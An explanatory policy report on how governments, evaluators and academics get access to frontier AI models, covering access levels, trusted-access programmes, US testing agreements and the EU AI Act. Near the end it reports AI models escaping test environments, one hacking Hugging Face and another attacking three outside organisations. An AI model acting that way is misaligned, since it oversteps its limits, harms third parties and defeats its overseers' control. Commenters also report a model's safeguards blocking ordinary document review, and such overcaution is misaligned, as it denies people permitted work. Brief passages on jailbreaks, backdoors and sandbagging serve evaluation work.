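# Government and academic access to frontier AI models: legal mandates and voluntary grants

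## What access to a frontier model means and why a few companies control it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The best known are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini, which write, program, analyse documents and carry out long technical tasks. A few private companies, called developers, train these models and keep them on computers that they own or rent. Governments, armed forces and universities mostly get access as customers, or through credits, free accounts and special arrangements that developers choose to grant and can withdraw. Some people want developers to keep deciding who gets access. Others want governments or independent researchers to have a legal right of access, or want public institutions to build computers and models of their own.

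Developers control access to closed models by keeping the weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces, to themselves. Anyone who holds this file can run, copy or alter the model. Users of a closed model instead send requests to a data centre, where the model runs, and receive only its answers. The developer can therefore log, filter, charge for or slow down requests, or cut a user off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take them back.

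*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The definition uses ability rather than spending or computing power because ability bears more directly on risk. Under any definition of this kind, an unchanged model leaves the frontier as better ones appear, so a grant of access to one named model loses value over time.

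### Using a model and studying one

Access to a model can mean access to use it, for work such as proving a theorem or finding flaws in software, or access to study it, to test its safety or find out how it works inside. A mathematician wants the strongest model available, long running times and a low price, and has little need to see the model's internals. A safety researcher may be content with last year's model if the developer lets outsiders retrain it and look inside.

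*Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 essay about safety groups outside the big companies, mostly argued that these groups should be able to use the best AI systems in their own research. One commenter replied that access for studying the models matters about as much, and that it depends on tools ordinary users never use.

### The levels of access

Black-box access is the lowest level. An outsider can send inputs and read outputs but can't see what happens in between. Paying customers have this much, and it is enough to find some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a tester might get working malware by wrapping the request in a short story. That would prove the model's refusals can be bypassed, but a thousand refusals would be much weaker evidence that they can't, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction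 of the possible inputs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that black-box methods have a poor record of detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model's behaviour.

A developer can go further and supply a version without safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitors that stop a model from helping with certain requests). When the public version refuses a question about a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether the model is unable to answer or its safeguards prevented it. Testing a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, largely resolves this uncertainty. The model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before replying, can also reveal that it is underperforming on a test. Charnock and colleagues classify helpful-only versions and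 raw chains of thought as black-box access because the tester still sees only text. But ordinary customers get neither, and in policy debates both belong with deep access, meaning anything beyond plain querying.

The next kind of access is to the model's probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a model would produce a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who can only sample answers needs about 30,000 queries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, because (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 is roughly 0.05. A tester who can see the probabilities can calculate how likely the answer is by multiplying those of its successive tokens, at least for that exact wording. The drawback for the developer is that outsiders can also use these probabilities to work out details of a model's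 architecture, as Charnock and colleagues note.

Fine-tuning means training the model further on data that the outsider picks. It shows whether safety training removed an ability or only hid it. If a short round of training on a few examples brings back expert answers about weapons chemistry, the knowledge was still in the model, and someone who stole the model or a careless customer could bring it back too.

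Access to internals lets researchers study the model's computation directly. Activations are the numbers that pass through the model's layers as it works, and gradients show how its output would change if those numbers or the weights changed. With activations, a researcher can build a probe, a small classifier that recognises the internal pattern associated with false statements, and then check for that pattern while the model gives a reassuring answer. Researchers have also altered activations directly and found abilities that prompting had missed. Charnock and colleagues reserve the term white-box access for full access to internals plus training on the outsider's own objectives. They consider it the most accurate basis for a risk assessment, but also the greatest risk to a developer's secrets. A developer can offer much of this access without releasing the weights, through a controlled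 interface or on its premises.

Some relevant facts are not in the model itself. For example, an evaluator can better judge which abilities to test for by knowing how much text on dangerous biology got past the training data filters. The list that Brundage and colleagues drew up also includes the company's computing logs, incident reports, approval emails and board minutes, as well as interviews with staff and directors. Logs that do not match the declared computing power could point to an undisclosed training run. Minutes and emails could show that managers released a model over the safety team's objections, which testing the model would not reveal.

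Outside testers also need enough time. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. A week is enough to run existing tests but usually too short to design new ones or repeat those that failed. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and place the best current practice on the first. They think the top two are not yet feasible, including the level that would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

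### Who wants access, and to what

Armed forces and intelligence agencies mainly want to use frontier models. They need models that run on classified networks, and they want them to sift intelligence, help plan operations and find weaknesses in an adversary's systems, without a commercial usage policy restricting tasks the law permits.

Government testers want to study models, preferably before public release. The two main bodies are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the two bodies uncovered safety problems that developers then fixed.

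Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research want much the same deep access, with enough time to use it and the freedom to publish. They depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, one participant thought an evaluator might reasonably keep quiet about special access so that other groups would not pester the company for the same. Another found it alarming that safety organisations would hold back complaints to make life easier for developers.

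Academic scientists who do research on AI want to examine a model's internals and fine-tune it, while biologists, physicists and mathematicians want to use the best model at a price their grants can cover.

Cyber defenders want to use models with fewer safeguards, and to do so before attackers have anything as good. A request to find an exploitable flaw looks the same whether it comes from the software's maintainers or from a criminal, so a filter that blocks criminals also blocks defenders. Developers have responded with trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users abilities that the public does not get. OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic has its Cyber Verification Program and Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release.

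### Why so few companies hold the models

Industry produced 87 (91.6 per cent) of the 95 notable AI models recorded for 2025, and academia working alone produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The list is hand-picked and includes models well short of the frontier, so it probably overstates what universities can do at the frontier.

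The cost of training is a large part of why a few companies control frontier models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that training Grok 4, which the company xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million. The estimate assumes about 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, rented at around $2 an hour. It is rough because the number of hours is based on vague company statements. An earlier Epoch AI study of 45 frontier models found that the cost of the final training run grew 2.4 times a year. If that pace has held, a frontier model released a year after Grok 4 would cost nearly $1.2 billion to train.

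The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips, needed to train and run a model. Only around $500 million went on the final runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs also took a minority of the research compute budget at two much smaller Chinese developers, 23 per cent at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. A public body that budgeted for only one training run could need four to ten times as much. A latecomer may be able to skip some experiments by learning from what worked for others, but Denain and Wu do not think data from three companies settle how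 much that saves.

Running models for customers is also expensive. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. It plans to spend as much as $567 billion, partly on its own data centres, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front. OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

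The private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity also rose, from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Public clusters' total power grew 1.8 times a year, while that of private clusters grew 2.7 times. By the end of 2025 five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of AI compute, according to a separate Epoch AI estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent it from such firms. A government that wants influence over access therefore has to deal with two sets of companies. National "sovereign AI" projects outside the United States made up about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI notes that companies seem to own most of those chips too.

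Chip scarcity is only part of the reason a few companies control frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-supplied developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the remaining hardware runs recommendation systems, smaller models and other firms' products. Outsiders lack both the money to bring enough of it together for one purpose and people who know how to use it.

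Top AI researchers are expensive to hire. Meta offered them what Epoch AI calls "enormous compensation packages" in 2025. Anthropic takes in roughly $14 million of revenue per employee and OpenAI roughly $6.5 million, so both can afford high salaries. Universities and the civil service don't offer comparable pay.

Companies keep much of what they have paid to learn secret. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data volume of several of their largest models. The spending pattern above suggests a commercial motive, because if most of the cost lies in finding out what works, a rival who learns the answer can avoid most of that cost. Rivals can learn something even from black-box access. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of using more than 13 million exchanges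 with Claude to train its own models on the answers, a practice known as distillation.

Developers also withhold models for safety reasons, and have done so since 2019. In February of that year OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to publish the full model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released a much smaller version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model's weights in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Many researchers had thought OpenAI was being too cautious, and some had called the decision publicity. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, but the episode established that a developer could treat publication as a safety decision and make that decision alone. Developers of the leading closed models no longer release the weights after a delay,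 as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

### The five causes of an access gap

An access gap is the difference between the models a developer's own staff can use and those outsiders can use. *Model access for third-parties* lists five causes, ordered by how much its author expected each to harm outside groups that want to use models.

The first is non-release, where a developer may keep its best model in-house or offer it only to chosen partners. According to the essay, the most powerful internal models were not on sale to the public at any price in late June 2026, partly because of government measures such as that month's export directive. Public releases of strong models later resumed, so June did not mark the permanent end of public access that the essay had described as possible but unlikely.

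The second issue is delay before release. Waiting a few weeks has put outsiders at little disadvantage in the past, because successive models differed only modestly. The essay's concern is that the delay could matter more if AI speeds up research on AI. Let U(T) be the factor by which the best internal model at time T multiplies a researcher's output. Outsiders who wait for a period δ work with U(T − δ), so the gap is the ratio U(T)/U(T − δ). This ratio stays constant under steady exponential growth but rises if growth is faster than exponential, even if the delay stays the same. The essay takes figures from a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project in which AI makes insiders 84 times faster at software research in February 2029, and outsiders three months behind only 9 times faster. The argument about the ratio doesn't depend on these figures, which are speculative and, as the essay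 acknowledges, probably overstate the gap, since outsiders tend to work in fields where AI helps less.

Safeguards are the third cause. Researchers complained about them in comments on the essay, whose author had doubted that they would matter much, having heard no complaints from outside safety researchers. One commenter said that safeguards against cyber misuse had been "a huge issue" for work on controlling AI systems. Another, who did strategy research, reported that Claude Fable, a new Anthropic model, regularly blocked work that involved only reviewing documents and thinking through problems. A METR staff member wrote that always being subject to Fable's safeguards would seriously hamper measurement of how well AI can do AI research. Outside testers could get access without safeguards only in some cases. METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its guardrails off, but Apollo Research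 had no such arrangement for Fable's restrictions on AI research. These are anecdotes from people with an interest in wider access, but they come from the groups the essay was meant to help.

Price and rate limits are the fourth cause. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so last year's frontier soon becomes cheap. The newest models remain expensive because they use more computation per task and are in high demand. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's capital spending by the biggest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion and judged that this still bought too little compute to meet demand. The essay expects philanthropists to cover the bill for safety groups if developers charge no mark-up, but that would not help a university chemistry department. Rate limits,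 which cap how many requests a user can send, can also leave an evaluator with too few samples for a statistically sound result.

Lack of fine-tuning ranks last on the list. Staff can train a model further for their own tasks, and outsiders often cannot. According to the essay, this should do little harm to outsiders who want to use the model, assuming that a model tuned for a developer's internal work will also do well at similar work elsewhere. For those who want to study the model, the ranking is roughly reversed. A researcher who wants to know what a model's safety training conceals can tolerate an old model and a long wait, but cannot do the experiment without a way to retrain the model or see inside it.

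## The case for letting developers decide who gets access

Developers set most of these limits themselves. People who want that to continue argue first that a developer knows its own model best. It has the training data, the test results and the records of attempted misuse, sometimes for months before outsiders know the model exists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of someone misusing an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and testing. In *Kicking the Tires*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Ball and Frazier (2026) write that developers increasingly understand what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse can prepare. They regard this lag as a problem, but while it lasts, hardly anyone except the developer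 can make an informed decision about access.

Developers can also act fast. In a June essay, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. A company can admit a hospital group on Monday and, if it notices suspicious requests on Wednesday, cut off the account that afternoon. If a statute listed the eligible users, a legislature would have to amend it to make such changes, and an agency that approved users would need a procedure for hearing evidence and giving reasons.

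Another argument for developer control is that the developer pays to run the model, and the public will blame it if a user does harm. Suppose a company refused a customer access to a model that can break into computers, a law forced it to grant access anyway, and criminals then stole the customer's login details. The company could fairly say that the government should bear the liability, but it could not say this if it had chosen the customer itself.

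A mandate would also give officials, and the politicians above them, a say in who qualifies, and CAISI's recent history suggests that politics could influence those decisions. According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher chosen to direct the centre, after four days, reportedly because of that connection. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). There is little reason to expect an agency in that condition to decide impartially which power companies may use a restricted model.

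### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-known case of a developer choosing its users. The company announced it on 7 April 2026 because of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic decided against general release because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably stop attackers from using the model's skill.

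Anthropic admitted eleven outside launch partners: the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Apple, the chip and network firms Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. They could use it to scan their own systems and open-source code, and were to share what they learned as far as they were able. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) commits up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if split equally among the roughly 50 initial organisations. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. At those prices, a job that reads 100 million tokens of code and writes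 10 million tokens of analysis would cost $3,750. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* puts the total at more than 200 companies and governments.

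The June announcement contains perhaps the best argument for leaving such decisions to a company. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models this good within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards, so selective access could give defenders only a short head start. A law that took a year to pass would have come too late for most of that head start.

In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger version of its Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest, Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware. They show a government photo ID, describe their work and should hear back within two days, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission to find weak points. A testing firm must prove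 its standing, for example with an accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. Anthropic aims to review these applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed it down. Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and sets no deadline. All three levels include current Mythos models, so in six months access to this class of model widened from about 50 organisations to any security researcher who could pay for a plan and pass the checks.

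### How OpenAI vets applicants

The access levels in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber differ mostly in what the model is allowed to do, rather than in what it is able to do. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with fewer refusals for vetted defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a limited preview for those who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI trained this last model mainly to refuse less, not to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

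OpenAI illustrated the difference with a published flaw in React Server Components, software for building websites. When a user requested code that exploits the flaw, the ordinary model refused or offered something harmless, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. The vetted version wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but would not attack a live site. GPT-5.5-Cyber also built a tool for attacking live sites and tested it on a local server. OpenAI's safeguards still block vetted defenders from using the models to steal passwords, deploy malware or break into other people's systems.

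Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the defensive work they plan, and supply whatever OpenAI needs to verify them. According to *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI's help page for applicants, staff weigh factors including identity, intended use and risk, and "approval is not automatic". Since June, individuals who use the most permissive models have also had to protect their accounts against phishing. Organisations can instead attest that their own login system protects against it. Without such a rule, a criminal who could not pass the vetting might steal the account of someone who had passed.

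OpenAI has a separate procedure for granting access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery that it launched in April 2026. In one test, the model made ten attempts to predict what unpublished RNA sequences do, and the best ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. The same ability could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, so OpenAI judges organisations on three principles, set out in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). An applicant must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have governance that prevents misuse, and confine the model to approved users in a secure setting. A drug company with a biosafety committee and a managed computer network can show all this fairly easily, but a biologist working alone probably can't.

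OpenAI first offered the programme to business customers in the United States, then opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. American university laboratories apply through a Rosalind Academic Plan, which has its own checks and is separate from the company's general accounts for academics. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that buying a subscription does not give access to the model. Selected public-health and biodefence projects can use it free.

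### Testing by agreement with the government

Developers also voluntarily let the government study their models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to let CAISI test their models, and they have since renegotiated those agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. CAISI can now examine models from all five companies before release, assess them again afterwards and do joint research with the developers.

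By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. This matters for nuclear or biological risks, where a good test question may itself be secret. The count doesn't show how deep the tests went or how often a developer changed something as a result.

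The companies can leave whenever they like. According to The Next Web, CAISI had fewer than 200 staff in May and no power to delay a release or demand documents. The administration seemed content with this. In September it announced another voluntary safety accord with the industry, and the vice president spoke of preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

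Ball and Frazier want to make greater use of these agreements. They doubt the president has the legal authority to compel testing, and think the government could get most of what it needs without compulsion. Under their proposal, a developer whose new model had materially new abilities would give it to CAISI two or three weeks before general release. CAISI would test it against published, objective criteria. If CAISI found a danger to power companies, local governments or other exposed groups, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks. CISA's director would decide whether a significant incident was likely to occur imminently. If so, the director could draw on an existing federal fund to help public bodies and private firms look for weaknesses, watch for intruders and strengthen their defences.

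Developers have reason to agree to a short government test before release, because it would offer them some protection against political blame and harsher laws. Ball and Frazier imagine a company that releases a strong hacking model days before the November elections. Losing candidates could blame the model for the result, and the company would struggle to refute them. CISA would have to handle what it learned from the test as carefully as it handles reports from private security researchers, or companies would come to expect cooperation to lead to leaks.

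The proposal would cost little, could be carried out quickly, and needs no new legislation. Its weak point is the companies' incentive to take part, which Ball and Frazier call "the biggest 'if'". Part of that incentive is fear of a mandatory regime, yet they argue that the president probably could not impose one, so the threat would have to come from Congress. The window of two or three weeks is also shorter than the EU code's 20 business days, and here the same period would have to cover preparation as well. Anthropic found in its first two months with Glasswing that verifying and patching flaws had become slower than finding them. Two or three weeks would allow a warning and some urgent fixes, but probably little more.

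### Keeping a model back from everyone

Developers can also choose to release nothing. On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, and delayed some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. He wrote that they were "not yet at the standard" more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. It separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that this delay was not a response to any particular incident.

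Supporters of discretion have this sort of decision in mind. Anthropic found the fault in its own filters and acted before anyone outside the company could have known about it. But Anthropic will also decide when the filters are good enough, and a university waiting for the next model doesn't know when that will be and has no say in it. A pause on general release doesn't have to apply to employees or vetted partners, so it can widen the access gap even when it is justified.

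Amodei doesn't think developers should have the final say on safety. In June he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The November essay added mandatory testing by agencies or licensed outsiders, and evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access". Anthropic has already let in such evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Under rules like these, a company would have to open its models to examiners and the government could stop a release, but the company could still choose its own customers. In practice, then, Amodei mostly defends letting developers decide who can use their models.

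### Objections and the developers' replies

Critics complain that developers choose by criteria nobody else can check. In April Anthropic described the 40-odd additional Glasswing members as organisations that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure". Thousands of other organisations fit that description, and those left out had no way of knowing why. Some of these choices also come close to foreign policy, because the company is deciding which countries' banks and power grids can prepare for a new kind of attack. Citizens would normally expect a government to answer for such decisions.

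Anthropic has since partly answered this objection. It now publishes the evidence it wants at each level, and an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons Anthropic might turn an organisation down. Anthropic considers the nature of the work, whether it can verify the applicant, and whether local law could force the applicant to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These reasons are sensible but broad. A skilled testing firm in a country with strong surveillance laws could meet every listed requirement and still be turned down, and could not predict this from the published rules.

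A refused applicant can't appeal to anyone outside the company. It can reapply to Anthropic after seven days, ideally with better evidence, and keep using the generally available models in the meantime. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anthropic would argue that a suspected attacker should not keep a hacking tool while a tribunal deliberates. That is a good reason for suspending access at once, but a much weaker reason for having no independent review afterwards, when an honest firm may have lost its contracts because of a mistaken suspension.

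The list of launch partners makes it easy to see why Anthropic is accused of favouring large customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with security firms that were not on the list. In *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, a report for the Daiwa Institute of Research in Japan, Tanabe (2026) considers restricted release a rational way for developers to manage risk but warns that it may leave those without access less capable and less competitive. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Such lobbying is easier for a firm that already has an account manager at Anthropic.

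Anthropic says it starts where a successful attack would hurt the most people, and a few very large companies do make much of the world's software. In August it also set up a fund to support smaller defenders, with $35 million in credits for organisations that help volunteers secure open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). The October rules let bug hunters and independent researchers apply in their own names. So the bias towards large companies was strongest at the beginning, although that was also when early access was most useful.

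The evidence favours Anthropic over the critics who dismissed its decision to withhold Mythos as a publicity move, a charge also made about GPT-2 in 2019. UK AISI found that the model could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. But a company can also have a commercial motive for restricting a dangerous model, since selective access lets it keep dangerous abilities away from criminals while charging approved customers for them, which Axios called "the best of both worlds". The testing agreements also serve the companies' interests as well as safety, because they help the companies argue that regulation is unnecessary.

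In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged accusations of hype and regulatory capture and replied that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". The November essay called the company's delays "costly". But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose on news of the pause. One day's trading can't establish anyone's motives, but it suggests that investors saw little conflict between this much caution and the company's profits. The pause is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if caution became very expensive.

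Leaving the choice to developers has not kept politics out of it either. According to The Next Web, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos beyond the launch partners. The US government now helps review every new application for the top level of access. Applicants can therefore face political judgement without the published standards and rights of appeal that a good statute would give them. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might be the "ideal home" for this work in the medium term, but in December the company was still running the programme itself.

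## The case for a legal right of access for governments

Governments, too, mostly need developers' permission to examine frontier models. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so developers decide which models its officials see, for how long and with which records. Supporters of a legal right of access argue that a state cannot regulate on this basis. An agency that had a week with a model and none of the developer's incident reports can say which tests the model passed, but not whether the developer withheld important evidence. If the agency first learns of a model's abilities on launch day, it also can't warn hospitals and power companies in advance.

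A published law may also protect developers better than private requests do. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from a British defence think tank, compares American and European practice. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary preview of new models for the US government, but the threshold for deciding which models it covers is classified. The EU claims a similar power in a published statute. Without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate alone. The Pentagon had recently designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a company in that position can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request. A shared standard would not remove the pressure, but developers could resist it more easily because every company would face the same demand and could go to court if an official asked for more.

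Like Amodei, OpenAI accepts some compulsion. In a June blueprint, it proposed mandatory government testing before release. Khan (2026) examined the blueprint clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

### What the EU's AI Act allows

The European Union has written the fullest right of this kind into law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Act covers any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters, so a Californian developer could avoid the rules only by giving up its European customers (amended text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

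Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand the technical records that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to check that they are following the rules. Article 92 adds access to the model itself. According to the European Commission's guide to *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model either to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm across the EU. It can evaluate a model for compliance only if the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough. Each request has to state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. National authorities can ask the Commission to use these powers but can't make such demands themselves.

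The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights, the servers that host it, and the means to inspect and alter its state while it runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, or more. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity so that rate limits don't make proper testing impossible. And it can order the developer to turn off any logging that would track Commission officials' work. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions and might train its next model to do well on them.

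The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call or directly from its scientific panel, a group of 60 specialists who, according to the European Commission, mostly work in universities. The panel can also prompt an investigation by warning the AI Office about a systemic risk. Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider whether they share owners, staff or money with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in the past 12 months, though such a contract does not automatically rule them out. That flexibility is probably necessary, since few people know how to test frontier models and many of them have worked with the companies that make them. For example, the panel includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

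A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same maximum as for breaking the safety rules. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. To do so, it must have made a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

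Developers get procedural rights in return. The Commission must specify what it wants to see, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. A developer can object that an appointed expert isn't independent. If the Commission plans a fine, the developer can see the preliminary findings and have outside lawyers and technical experts read most of the file, and it gets at least 21 days to reply. The Commission has to protect business secrets, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine. A security firm that Anthropic turns away from its Cyber Verification Program has no comparable rights.

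### What counts as "appropriate" access

The Commission cannot test every model itself, so it relies heavily on the outside evaluators whom developers bring in. The EU's Code of Practice calls for these evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time. It treats 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations but otherwise leaves "appropriate" largely undefined. Access may count as appropriate if it follows "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but the Code does not explain when each of these applies.

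Charnock and colleagues propose filling this gap by assigning a level of access to each of the three phrases. Best practice would mean black-box access and minimal information, which might be enough for a small update to an existing model. The state of the art would mean a partial view of the model's internals and substantial information, for a model with significantly greater abilities. The third phrase would mean full white-box access and comprehensive information, reserved for a step change in ability or for cases where the decision to release depends on the results. They expect these standards to change over time.

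Their scheme would give a regulator something definite to enforce, but developers have no duty to follow it. A developer could limit outside testers to sending prompts to a much stronger model and call this best practice because its competitors did the same. If all companies give evaluators little access, that becomes the norm against which the Commission judges them. Article 92 only partly solves this problem. It lets the Commission get deep access for its own officials and appointed experts, but evaluators chosen by a developer still have to accept the access they are given.

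### The first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first use of these powers followed two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Supporters of a legal right have this sort of case in mind, because two companies willing to cooperate still did not hand over enough for the regulator to do its job.

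Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

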